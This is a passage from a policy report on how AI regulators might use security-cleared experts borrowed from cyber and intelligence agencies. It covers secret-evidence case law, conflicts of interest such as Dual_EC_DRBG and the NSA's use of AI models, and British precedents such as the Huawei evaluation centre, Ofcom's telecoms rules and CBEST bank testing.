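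4. It must therefore base its finding on weaker public grounds, or on secret grounds that it can't defend in court.

The AI Office is most exposed to this problem because it can impose fines, which it would have to justify. The British and American institutes impose no penalties, but they still have to persuade developers, who may not spend millions on a new defence if the warning comes without reasons.

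The second step doesn't always hold, since the expert may use a secret only to work out where to look. With permission, the specialist from ANSSI could suggest that the AI Office ask for records of all remote access to the developer's servers. If the records showed that any employee could reach the model weights remotely, the AI Office could cite those records and leave the American report out of the file. But if the records looked normal and only intelligence services knew of the flaw in the chip, the AI Office would have no case without the report.

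### Kadi II: a borrowed conclusion without evidence

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in Kadi II in 2013. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a UN committee had listed him as a supporter of terrorism. The committee gave the European Commission a summary of its reasons but none of the evidence.

The judgment, published by BAILII, an online law archive, put the burden of proof on the EU authority. The authority doesn't have to produce everything it knows, but what it produces must support its reasons, and the court must disregard any that are unsupported. The authority can't use secrecy as a reason to withhold evidence from the judges, although they may agree to keep it from the person concerned.

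The court rejected all five reasons in the summary. It found the allegation that Kadi owned Albanian firms that passed money to extremists too vague, because the summary left out the dates and the names of the firms and extremists. The other four reasons were specific enough, but no adequate evidence supported them. One of them relied on events in 1992, which might have justified listing him in 2002 but could not by themselves justify keeping him on the list in 2008.

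European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) emphasises that Kadi won because nobody had substantiated the allegations against him, and that the Commission was not at fault for failing to disclose evidence it didn't have. An AI regulator could end up in the Commission's position. If ANSSI told the AI Office only that a developer's defences were inadequate, the AI Office would be unable to prove it.

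The judgment can also help the regulator, because one well-supported reason can be enough to uphold a decision even if the others fail. The AI Office could therefore win on a public ground, such as an unguarded copy of the weights, without proving its secret suspicion about the chip. But the court linked this rule to the preventive purpose of sanctions, so it might not apply in the same way to a fine.

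### ZZ: what the person must be told

In June 2013, a few weeks before Kadi II, the same court ruled on how much a person must be told about a secret case against them. Britain had refused entry on security grounds to ZZ, a French-Algerian man who had lived there for 15 years. A British tribunal upheld the refusal and gave its full reasons in a closed judgment that he could not read. The tribunal acknowledged that the government had disclosed "little of the case against" him.

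In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union distinguished the grounds for a decision from the evidence behind them. The government must always tell the person affected the essence of the grounds. It may withhold evidence whose release would endanger people or reveal an agency's methods, but it must prove the risk to a court. The judges must also consider whether to give less weight to evidence that the person has not been able to answer.

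When the case returned to the English Court of Appeal, the judges confirmed that the need to protect evidence could not justify withholding the essence of the grounds, as WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014) records. The ruling concerned an EU citizen's right to enter a country, but the lawyer Samantha Knights, quoted by Judging the Charter, a project on EU fundamental rights, argued that its broad terms should apply to other cases.

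If the same standard applied to the AI Office, it might be able to keep the American source secret, but it would probably have to tell the developer that the problem was remote access to the developer's servers. If the flaw was newly discovered, even that could reveal the secret, and the originator might then prefer to let the case fail.

### Article 346 and the cost of withholding evidence

France could refuse to give the AI Office the chip report under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the exemption for essential security interests. In ZZ, the court rejected the Italian government's argument that this article and the treaty rule making national security each country's own responsibility put the case outside EU law.

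The Commission must still prove its case when a member state exercises its right to withhold evidence. If France withholds the report, the AI Office has to work without it, and any finding that depends on it is likely to fail in court.

In a more recent case, Estonia's technical regulator, a civilian body, refused on security grounds to let the telecoms company Elisa use certain equipment, according to Cobalt's *Considerations for the restriction of technology on national security*. The equipment was Huawei's. In March 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general whose opinions advise the EU court but do not bind it, concluded that countries may exclude a manufacturer on security grounds but that the measure must be proportionate. Courthouse News interprets her opinion as requiring real evidence of a threat.

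### Closed hearings in Britain

British courts can examine secret evidence without showing it to the other side. In the immigration tribunal that heard ZZ's case, the person and their lawyers leave the room, and a "special advocate" who can read the secret evidence and question witnesses argues for the person. After seeing the evidence, the advocate needs the tribunal's permission to discuss the case with the person.

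The tribunal can order the government to provide a summary. If the government refuses, the judges can stop it from relying on the hidden evidence. These powers give the government a reason to disclose as much as it safely can.

The Justice and Security Act 2013 allowed closed hearings in ordinary civil cases in the higher courts. If the government gets its proposed power to inspect AI companies, a developer that challenged an inspection could face a closed hearing. These hearings are exempt from the rule that keeps intercepted communications out of British courts, so GCHQ could show a judge its best evidence. The ZZ ruling no longer binds British courts because the country has left the EU, but the European Convention on Human Rights still guarantees a fair hearing.

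The secret evidence may also turn out not to matter. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held its first closed hearing, in a case where Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, challenged the Treasury for cutting it off from Britain's financial markets. The justices found that the secret judgment they had examined made no difference to the appeal. They ruled for the bank, partly because the Treasury had not given it a chance to respond beforehand.

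### The unnamed algorithms of December 2026

A recent warning about encryption shows how much the public can learn when officials share a finding but not the reasons behind it. On December 2, 2026, the NSA announced that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

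The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When journalists asked who had made it and why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred them to the NSA. Under originator control, an agency can vouch for a finding it received from another agency, but the originating agency decides what the public may know about it.

Outsiders could conclude that the weakness was separate from research Anthropic had published that week on newer, "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and expected the problem to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals. The NCSC kept its timetable for organisations to move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030.

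They could not tell which products were affected, how much an attack would cost or how soon someone else might rediscover it. They also could not tell whether the NCSC had checked the mathematics itself or relied on the NSA. If it had relied on the NSA, its confirmation would add less than a second opinion normally does.

The lack of detail confused even specialists. The NSA joined two other agencies in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread" threat, but separately urged operators of the most sensitive networks to hurry. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, nevertheless wrote that the NSA disagreed with the US government's reassurance that there was no immediate threat. The NSA's two messages may be compatible, since a weakness that only a state can exploit matters much more to a military network than to a shop. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as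 government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised companies to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* confirmed on December 5 that each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so the public knew who had made the discoveries but still couldn't check them. By contrast, when the NCSC judged that Anthropic's published research did not threaten post-quantum encryption (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*), outside cryptographers could read the research and disagree.

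The warning was useful despite the secrecy because the advice to move to post-quantum encryption was much the same whatever the details were. The warning also didn't accuse any company of breaking the law. A developer told only that its defences are inadequate is in a worse position, because it doesn't know what to fix and has good reason to dispute the finding.

### Partial remedies and their costs

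The lending agency can write a declassified summary. American intelligence reports sometimes include a shorter version for wider distribution that leaves out sources and methods. As a rough test, drawn from the Kadi judgment, the summary should be specific enough for the developer to answer. "Weak supplier controls" would probably fail, while "contractors could open the server room without an escort in May" gives the developer something to confirm or refute. But each added detail makes it easier for a foreign service to work out the source, and the agency that produced the intelligence may take weeks to approve the wording, or may refuse.

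A yes-or-no finding is faster and reveals less. It can help an official decide whether to investigate further or whether to delay an optional partnership with a developer. But it is poor support for a fine, and the official can't tell a firm "no" from a cautious one.

The regulator could also get security clearances for several of its own people, who should include the official who signs the decision and at least one lawyer. If only the borrowed expert is cleared, the expert must ask the official to sign an assessment whose reasons the official can't read. A cleared group could read the full reasons, question the lending agency and look for public evidence that supports the same conclusion. The regulator would have to pay for vetting and secure rooms, and wait for the vetting to finish.

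Security-cleared judges and advocates can test secret evidence in court. Since 2015, the EU's General Court, where a developer would normally first challenge a fine, has had a procedure for considering security information that one side cannot see. The regulator would still need the originator's permission to give the court that information.

The developer can't correct mistakes in evidence it never sees. Suppose this evidence described a dangerous connection between the office network and the servers that held the weights. The developer's engineers might know that they had removed the connection months earlier, but a special advocate who couldn't ask them might never find out.

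## Conflicts of interest when the lender also spies and buys AI

Even when secrecy rules let a borrowed expert speak freely, the agency that employs the expert may have a stake in what they conclude. The agency may hack foreign computers itself, and so benefit when vulnerabilities go unfixed. It may want to use the developer's models. It also belongs to a government that may be in dispute with the developer.

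These conflicts affect the lending agencies unequally:

| Agency | Does it hack for intelligence? | Does it want the developers' models? | Is its government in dispute with a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Yes | Yes; it reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos | Yes; its own parent department is fighting Anthropic in court |
| CISA | No | Yes; it reportedly uses Mythos to check code | Yes, as part of the same government |
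| GCHQ and NCSC | Yes, through GCHQ | Yes; the NCSC has used AI models to search government code | No comparable public dispute |
| ANSSI | No | Unclear, but France has an interest in Mistral's success | No comparable public dispute |
| BSI | No | Unclear | No comparable public dispute |
| ENISA | No | It is to run a platform for testing models | The Commission is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic as their regulator |

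France and Germany kept their cyber agencies separate from their intelligence services partly to avoid the conflict over hacking. BSI grew out of the cipher office of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, and became a separate civilian agency in 1991. In France, the foreign intelligence service and the armed forces carry out hacking, so a company can show ANSSI its weak points without showing them directly to an organization that hacks. The separation is incomplete because both agencies exchange information with their countries' intelligence services.

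### Whether to repair a flaw or keep it

An intelligence agency that discovers a software flaw can tell the maker, who will normally fix it, or keep it secret and use it against foreign targets, which leaves everyone else who runs the software exposed. The United States and Britain each have an "equities process" for weighing these interests.

The American process dates from 2008 and 2009, according to EPIC's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. In December 2013 a presidential review group urged the government to disclose flaws unless it had a clear national security need to keep them. The White House published most of the current rules in 2017. They work roughly as follows:

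1. An agency that finds a new flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA and proposes to disclose or keep it.
2. The secretariat informs the other agencies, which have five working days to object.
3. If the agencies can't agree, a review board decides. Its members include the NSA and the CIA, but also the departments of commerce, state, treasury and homeland security.
4. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the maker should normally hear within seven working days. If it decides to keep the flaw, it reconsiders each year.

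TechTarget reported that some critics saw a conflict of interest in the NSA's role as secretariat, particularly because the NSA also takes charge of flaws in equipment it has certified. The secretariat organises the discussion and keeps the records but doesn't decide alone. It also drafts annual statistics for Congress and the public, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). The public figures for fiscal 2023 listed 39 disclosed flaws but not how many the government had kept secret.

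The British process, as GCHQ described it in 2018, starts from the assumption that the government will disclose a flaw. Specialists from the intelligence agencies and the NCSC consider each case, and a board that includes other departments takes the harder ones. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees the process, which gives the defenders a strong voice, but the chief executive still works for GCHQ. An independent commissioner reviews how the process works.

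These reviews only partly resolve the conflict in security assessments, although they are usually defended as a way to prevent an agency from simply hoarding what it finds. Suppose an NSA specialist on loan to CAISI finds a flaw in the server software that guards an American developer's model weights. The NSA has little reason to want that developer exposed, but a Chinese laboratory may run the same software. The review board could then decide to keep the flaw secret, and the specialist could not warn the developer.

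The American rules also exclude badly configured systems, so no review would require the NSA to tell anyone if the specialist found an unguarded copy of the weights. An earlier version allowed an agency that had requested an evaluation to learn of any flaws immediately, before the review was finished. An agreement between CAISI and the NSA could require the NSA to give this immediate notice to both CAISI and the developer.

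### Dual_EC_DRBG

The best-known case of this conflict affecting a civilian body's work involves random number generators, which computers use to make encryption keys. Encryption depends on nobody being able to guess these keys, but anyone who can predict a generator's output can work them out.

In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four random number generators. The NSA had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was far slower than the others. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number means adding the point to itself that many times. This is easy, but working backwards from the result to find the number is practically impossible.

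The generator holds a secret number, *s*. In each round it does two things:

- It calculates *s*Q and outputs the point's horizontal coordinate, leaving out 16 bits.
- It calculates *s*P and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

At a cryptography conference in August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained how someone could build a back door into this design. If the person who chose the points knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q, they can take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to get a list of candidates for *s*Q. Multiplying the right one by *d* gives *s*P, because *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q), and *s*P contains the next secret number. With about 32 bytes of output, they can identify the right candidate and predict everything the generator produces afterwards.

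Nobody could tell from the points whether the NSA knew *d*, and Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse it of knowing. But the NSA had supplied the points without showing how it chose them. Emails that NIST later released show that John Kelsey, one of its cryptographers, asked about *Q* in 2004. A colleague on the drafting group replied that the NSA had rejected an open method of choosing it and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly.

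NIST kept the generator in its standard for years after the warning. In September 2013 *The New York Times*, using documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included influencing commercial products and standards. Within days of the report, NIST advised against using the generator. It dropped the generator from a draft standard in April 2014 and finished withdrawing it in June 2015.

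In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly adding a back door. The NSA's research director later said it was regrettable that the agency had kept supporting the generator after researchers warned in 2007 of a possible back door, but he did not admit that there was one.

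A weakness that suits one intelligence service can also help another, and someone else did later exploit the same design. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced Juniper's version of Q in 2012, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

The NSA has also used secret knowledge to strengthen a standard. Parts of the encryption standard DES protected against a method of attack that academic researchers published only around 1990. Outsiders in the 1970s had suspected that the NSA had hidden a back door in those parts. But the NSA had also favoured a shorter key, which made DES easier to break by trying every possible key. NIST therefore can't safely accept all of the NSA's advice or reject all of it.

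In 2014 a panel of outside experts convened by NIST's advisory committee recommended that NIST build up its own cryptographic staff and work more closely with outside researchers. NIST could still consult the NSA, but it needed enough expertise to assess the agency's advice and reject it where necessary. An AI body likewise needs staff who can question a borrowed expert's method, even if they could not have done the work themselves.

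Outsiders could find the problem in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the algorithm. They cannot inspect a classified test of an AI model or a confidential assessment of a developer's network, so an AI body would depend much more on its own staff to notice problems.

### Using the models it judges

The NSA was using Anthropic's models before its director received the power to designate covered frontier models. According to news reports cited by a federal court, it began deploying Mythos around April 2026. In June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive cyber operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency (cited in Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*).

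A later *New York Times* report, summarised by Defense One, described the use as experimental. The NSA was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. CISA was meanwhile reportedly using Mythos to look for flaws in government code (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*).

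Wanting to use a model could bias the NSA in either direction. It might overlook weak security to stay on good terms with the developer. It would also have a reason to designate more models, because a designation can give the government early access. The embedded engineers might also learn how the NSA tests models, including their own company's. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened.

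Using the models also teaches the NSA things it could hardly learn otherwise. Staff who have used Mythos to try to break into a well-defended network know more about its abilities than staff who have only run a short test. An agency that relies on a model for secret work also has a strong interest in keeping foreign spies out of the developer's systems, so being a customer could make the NSA a stricter judge of security as well as a more lenient one.

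The NSA could reduce the conflict by having staff who use AI models give evidence, while a separate team with no part in buying the models reaches the finding. In a June 2026 directive, the White House told intelligence agencies to buy from several suppliers, which also reduces the conflict somewhat, but it told them to obtain the most advanced models without delay as well.

The NSA's access also depends on politics. The June export controls on Anthropic temporarily cut parts of the agency off from one of the company's models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

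### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In March 2026 the NSA's parent department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. The dispute began over contract terms. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

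The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to declare the company a security risk or to use a law that would treat it as essential to national security and compel it to supply the models. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered that the company be declared a security risk.

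Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote a four-page security assessment on March 2, the first working day after the order. The department's rules required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

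Michael's memo warned of back doors and suggested that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

One of the department's security agencies had earlier cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in 2025 officials approved Claude for sensitive unclassified data. The court found no record of supply-chain concerns from before the dispute.

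On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the designation violated the procurement law it was based on and appeared to be a pretext. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

The department had also designated Anthropic under a broader 2018 law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review that designation. On September 25 the court ruled for the government, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a bad motive. In the majority's view, Anthropic controls how Claude behaves by training each new version, and the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges found that the department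 had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the law covered deception and sabotage, but not a supplier that openly enforces restrictions in its contract. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

The two rulings disagree less than their outcomes suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the rulings differ on whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, and that question matters most for judging whether a conflict of interest distorted the finding.

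On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take it. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court decides otherwise. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were preparing in September to move all the department's classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. It is unclear whether or how this affected the NSA's use of Mythos.

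Supporters of the designation argue that an elected government must be able to set its own security policy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute agrees with Judge Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its model.

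That is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker one for presenting a disagreement over terms as a security finding. A regulator that read only the label might conclude that Anthropic was easy to hack or could secretly control its models, but the court record supports neither conclusion.

Borrowing an NSA specialist to assess Anthropic during such a dispute would be awkward, because the specialist's superiors answer to the defense secretary, who has publicly called the company a danger. CAISI could not fully correct for this, since it faces White House pressure of its own. A foreign institute might be more independent, but it would need Anthropic's consent and possibly the US government's permission.

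### Evidence that a conflict had changed a finding

An agency's conflict of interest doesn't prove that it reached the wrong conclusion. To show that, an investigator would need evidence such as:

- A draft finding that officials reversed without new technical evidence.
- A second team, with no stake in the outcome, that examined the same evidence and reached a different conclusion.
- Two developers with the same weakness, of which the agency criticised only the one in dispute with the government.
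- Records of a flaw that the agency found in a developer's systems and kept for its own use.

A single disagreement between teams would be weak evidence of bias, since good specialists often disagree about security. A pattern that favoured the agency's suppliers or hurt its government's opponents would be much stronger evidence. Outsiders had plausible technical reasons to suspect Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007, but they needed leaked memos to connect their suspicion to the NSA's intentions.

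There is no public evidence of this kind for any cyber agency's finding about an AI model or a developer's defences. This absence is only slightly reassuring, because the agencies have published no designations or security assessments that outsiders could compare.

The Anthropic designation is the closest case. Michael, a negotiator with a stake in the outcome, wrote the risk assessment after his superior had announced the result, and it contradicted the department's earlier vetting without new technical evidence. But Michael oversees research and engineering, and nothing in the court's account suggests that the NSA helped write the assessment. The case shows how a government dispute can shape a security finding, but not whether the NSA's specialists would have gone along with it.

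## What cyber agencies' help to telecoms and bank supervisors shows

No cyber agency has published a security assessment of an AI developer. But Britain's NCSC and its parent, GCHQ, have helped assess telecoms companies and banks for more than a decade, and many of the results are public. GCHQ oversaw a laboratory that examined Huawei equipment, and the NCSC advises the telecoms regulator, Ofcom. The NCSC also plays a small part in a Bank of England scheme in which private firms attack banks' computer systems to find weaknesses.

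### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

British telecoms operators used a wide range of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company. To manage the risk to national security, Huawei and the government agreed to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded the centre. Its staff examined Huawei's products and source code (the instructions its programmers wrote) for weaknesses attackers could use. They needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence agencies, which typically took six months to get. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017.

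From 2014 a board oversaw the centre. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from the centre, Huawei, government departments and telecoms operators. Under the terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, GCHQ made the final decision if members disagreed. GCHQ also led the appointment of the centre's senior staff, and the NCSC approved the list of products to examine.

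These rules were meant to stop the centre from being lenient with Huawei, which funded it. The accountancy firm EY also checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered with the centre's budget, hiring or reports, and repeatedly found no major concerns. But the NCSC, not EY, assessed the technical work, so the board relied on the NCSC's opinion of a team whose leaders GCHQ had helped to choose.

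The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) still advised the government that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated", but its *Annual Report 2018* (2018) could give only "limited assurance". The centre had completed 27 product evaluations in 2017, but its staff could not be sure that the source code they read matched the software running in British networks. To check, they tried to build working software from the source code and compare it with the version Huawei supplied. They had managed this for only one of the four products in the trial, and no operator was using that version yet.

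The board again gave only limited assurance in 2019. In 2018 the centre's 38 staff evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A later version of the base station software had only six copies but still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. In places, Huawei's programmers made commands with safe-sounding names run unsafe ones, which could mislead anyone checking the code. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

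Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software, but the HCSEC Oversight Board regarded this as a budget with no plan for how to use it. HCSEC had described many of the same problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings. Skilled examiners with access to the code therefore found the problems years before anyone could get the company to fix them.

The 2020 report left the level of assurance unchanged, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) was more mixed. Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported during 2020, and the source code for eight product builds could now be matched to the finished software. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

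### What the government did about Huawei

The two "limited assurance" findings did not lead to a ban. The board had stressed that it was not judging how secure British networks were at the time and had no power over what operators bought. On January 28, 2020, the government advised operators on how to limit their use of high-risk suppliers. One condition for using Huawei was that the centre continue its work.

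The government changed course on July 14, 2020, when it announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. After the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei that May, the NCSC was concerned that it and the centre could no longer give enough assurance about some products. The NCSC's advice affected the decision mainly because the agency expected to lose the ability to judge future equipment, since the flaws it already knew about had seemed manageable. In October 2022 the government issued legally binding directions to operators, according to Ofcom's *Guidance for communications providers and operators of essential services*.

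American sanctions also reduced the centre's output, because it was part of Huawei's British business and so had been on a US trade blacklist since May 2019. Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it into a separate company in November 2020. In the same year, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine, and the board had to insist that this freedom was vital. This was a weakness of relying on an agreement with the company instead of a law.

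Under this arrangement, the cyber agency set the testing work and the company being tested paid for it. Telecoms operators learned a great deal about their equipment from the results. Ofcom, the civilian regulator, probably learned less, since the board's published list of members includes nobody from it. The NCSC remained the main judge throughout.

### Ofcom and the NCSC

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave a civilian regulator the leading role in judging the operators themselves. It divides the work as follows:

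- The government makes the rules, including a code of practice with 258 measures for large and medium-sized companies.
- The NCSC advises the government on the code and Ofcom on technical questions.
- Ofcom checks whether companies comply and can fine them.
- A government minister decides what to do about high-risk suppliers such as Huawei, and Ofcom only collects information about compliance.

The *Joint statement from Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre*, published while Parliament was still considering the bill, describes the NCSC as an "independent source of technical expertise only", with no formal role in Ofcom's decisions. The NCSC advises Ofcom case by case, and the code serves as published guidance. The two bodies expected Ofcom to need less advice as it built up its own expertise.

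The statement also limits what the NCSC and Ofcom tell each other. The NCSC passes on intelligence about threats to the companies Ofcom regulates, but neither body shares commercially confidential or sensitive information unless the company agrees. If hackers break into a phone company and the NCSC helps, it will not give Ofcom details of the incident without the company's consent. This makes companies more willing to ask for help, but Ofcom may not hear about a serious weakness from the people who know most about it. The act partly makes up for this by requiring companies to report significant security incidents to Ofcom themselves.

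Some of the NCSC's knowledge has led to public rules. The NCSC knew that attackers were using British "global titles", addresses that give access to the worldwide mobile signalling system, to track people and intercept text messages. In April 2025, after working with the NCSC and the industry, Ofcom banned operators from leasing these addresses. It could do so under its existing powers over phone numbers, without publishing the intelligence behind the NCSC's warning.

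### How Ofcom built its own team

During the debate on the bill, some people doubted that Ofcom could recruit and keep enough specialists. According to its first security report (Ofcom, 2025), Ofcom finished recruiting in early 2024, a little over two years after the act passed. Most of the recruits were technical staff, but Ofcom also needed more lawyers and enforcement officers. It had no particular concerns about staffing at that point, though it still found it hard to keep enough skilled people.

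The new team was soon able to question companies' answers. It found, for example, that some companies' protections for the signalling system seemed inadequate, and that others had not explained theirs. Ofcom and the NCSC also keep a joint list of problems with the code for the government to consider when it revises the rules.

Ofcom's second report (2026) covers the year to September 2025. Ofcom was supervising 38 companies and had assessed their progress on 67 of the 258 measures. It saw improvements, including better management of old equipment, but about half of the largest companies seemed likely to miss deadlines for controlling who can access their systems. More than half of the largest also appeared to find it impractical or too expensive to test new equipment properly before signing a contract.

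Most of this evidence came from companies' written answers. In its first two years under the new rules, Ofcom did not use its formal powers to enter premises or order security assessments. It plans to make more use of inspections and targeted tests. Even with a clear legal mandate, the regulator took about four years from the passing of the act to reach this stage.

By September 2025, Ofcom had imposed one fine under the act, a £17.5 million penalty for BT over an outage in June 2023 that disrupted emergency calls for more than ten hours. Ofcom has not yet had to defend a fine that depended on a judgement about hackers, so its experience provides little evidence of how borrowed technical advice would hold up in court.

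The NCSC's help still matters most when a foreign state is involved. Ofcom worked with the NCSC and the government on Britain's response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group that broke into telecoms networks around the world. Their discussions with the major companies showed that some needed to get better at searching their own networks for intruders. The group exploited known flaws and old equipment, so a civilian team could have spotted some of the weaknesses without secret intelligence. But the NCSC has a clear advantage in finding out which companies the group was targeting.

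### Evaluations of the telecoms rules

According to the government's summary of the second report, Ofcom found that the rules were "proving effective" and recommended no specific changes. The finding is encouraging but not independent, since Ofcom runs the system it was assessing.

The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* requires the government to publish a fuller review of the rules' impact and effectiveness within five years of the act's passage, by mid-November 2026. The government asked for evidence in August, and Digital Policy Alert's *Government inquiry into Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 sections 1 to 13* (2026) gives October 12 as the closing date. The review does not appear to have come out by early December.

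The UK government has revised the code, and its *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026) credits the NCSC's advice and feedback from Ofcom and the industry. Ofcom had warned in its first report that companies were more likely to complete their improvements if the code stayed the same, because some had already started programmes that would run until 2028.

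### CBEST: simulated attacks on banks

CBEST, which began in 2014, tests whether important banks, insurers and other financial firms can withstand a realistic cyber attack. The Bank of England runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank, and the Financial Conduct Authority. Testers attack the systems a firm uses every day. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts this approach with a traditional audit.

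A test has five main steps:

1. The regulators and the firm agree on which important services to test.
2. A specialist intelligence company works out who might plausibly attack those services, and how.
3. An accredited private team imitates those attackers on the firm's live systems, while the regulators oversee the exercise.
4. The testers and the firm examine how far the attack got and how well the firm detected and responded to it.
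5. The firm draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulators follow its progress.

The regulators then publish the common lessons without naming the firms. The latest annual summary, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), covers 13 tests. Testers successfully used 469 attack tactics, an average of 36 per test. They imitated attackers such as highly capable states, criminal groups and malicious insiders.

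Many of the weaknesses were basic:

- Firms had not installed security updates or had set up their systems inconsistently.
- Employees stored passwords in spreadsheets or on shared drives.
- Too many accounts had more access than they needed.
- Poorly separated networks let an intruder move from one system to another.
- Monitoring systems missed early signs of an attack.
- Helpdesk staff did not properly check who was calling.

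The firms also rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and their scores were above the targets in every category. A supervisor who read only these ratings could have formed a much better impression of the firms than the attacks justified. The same problem could arise when the EU AI Office asks developers to describe their defences in writing.

Private testers, rather than the NCSC, carry out the commissioned attacks in CBEST. In the annual summary, the NCSC contributes published guidance with examples of how known groups operate, such as Volt Typhoon, which has targeted American infrastructure and uses stolen but valid login details to stay inside a network. The regulators can therefore run the scheme without borrowing hackers from an intelligence agency, as long as enough good private testers are available. The regulators encourage firms to change testers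 between tests because different teams find different things.

The supervisor learns less when a private team's attack fails than when it succeeds, because a state might still succeed with secret tools the team lacks. The same is true of attempts to steal model weights.

Ofcom runs a similar scheme for telecoms companies, TBEST, with the NCSC and the government, according to Ofcom's *Our network security and network resilience work*.

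### How far this carries over to AI developers

The methods carry over better than the conditions that made them work:

| | Huawei centre | Ofcom | CBEST | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
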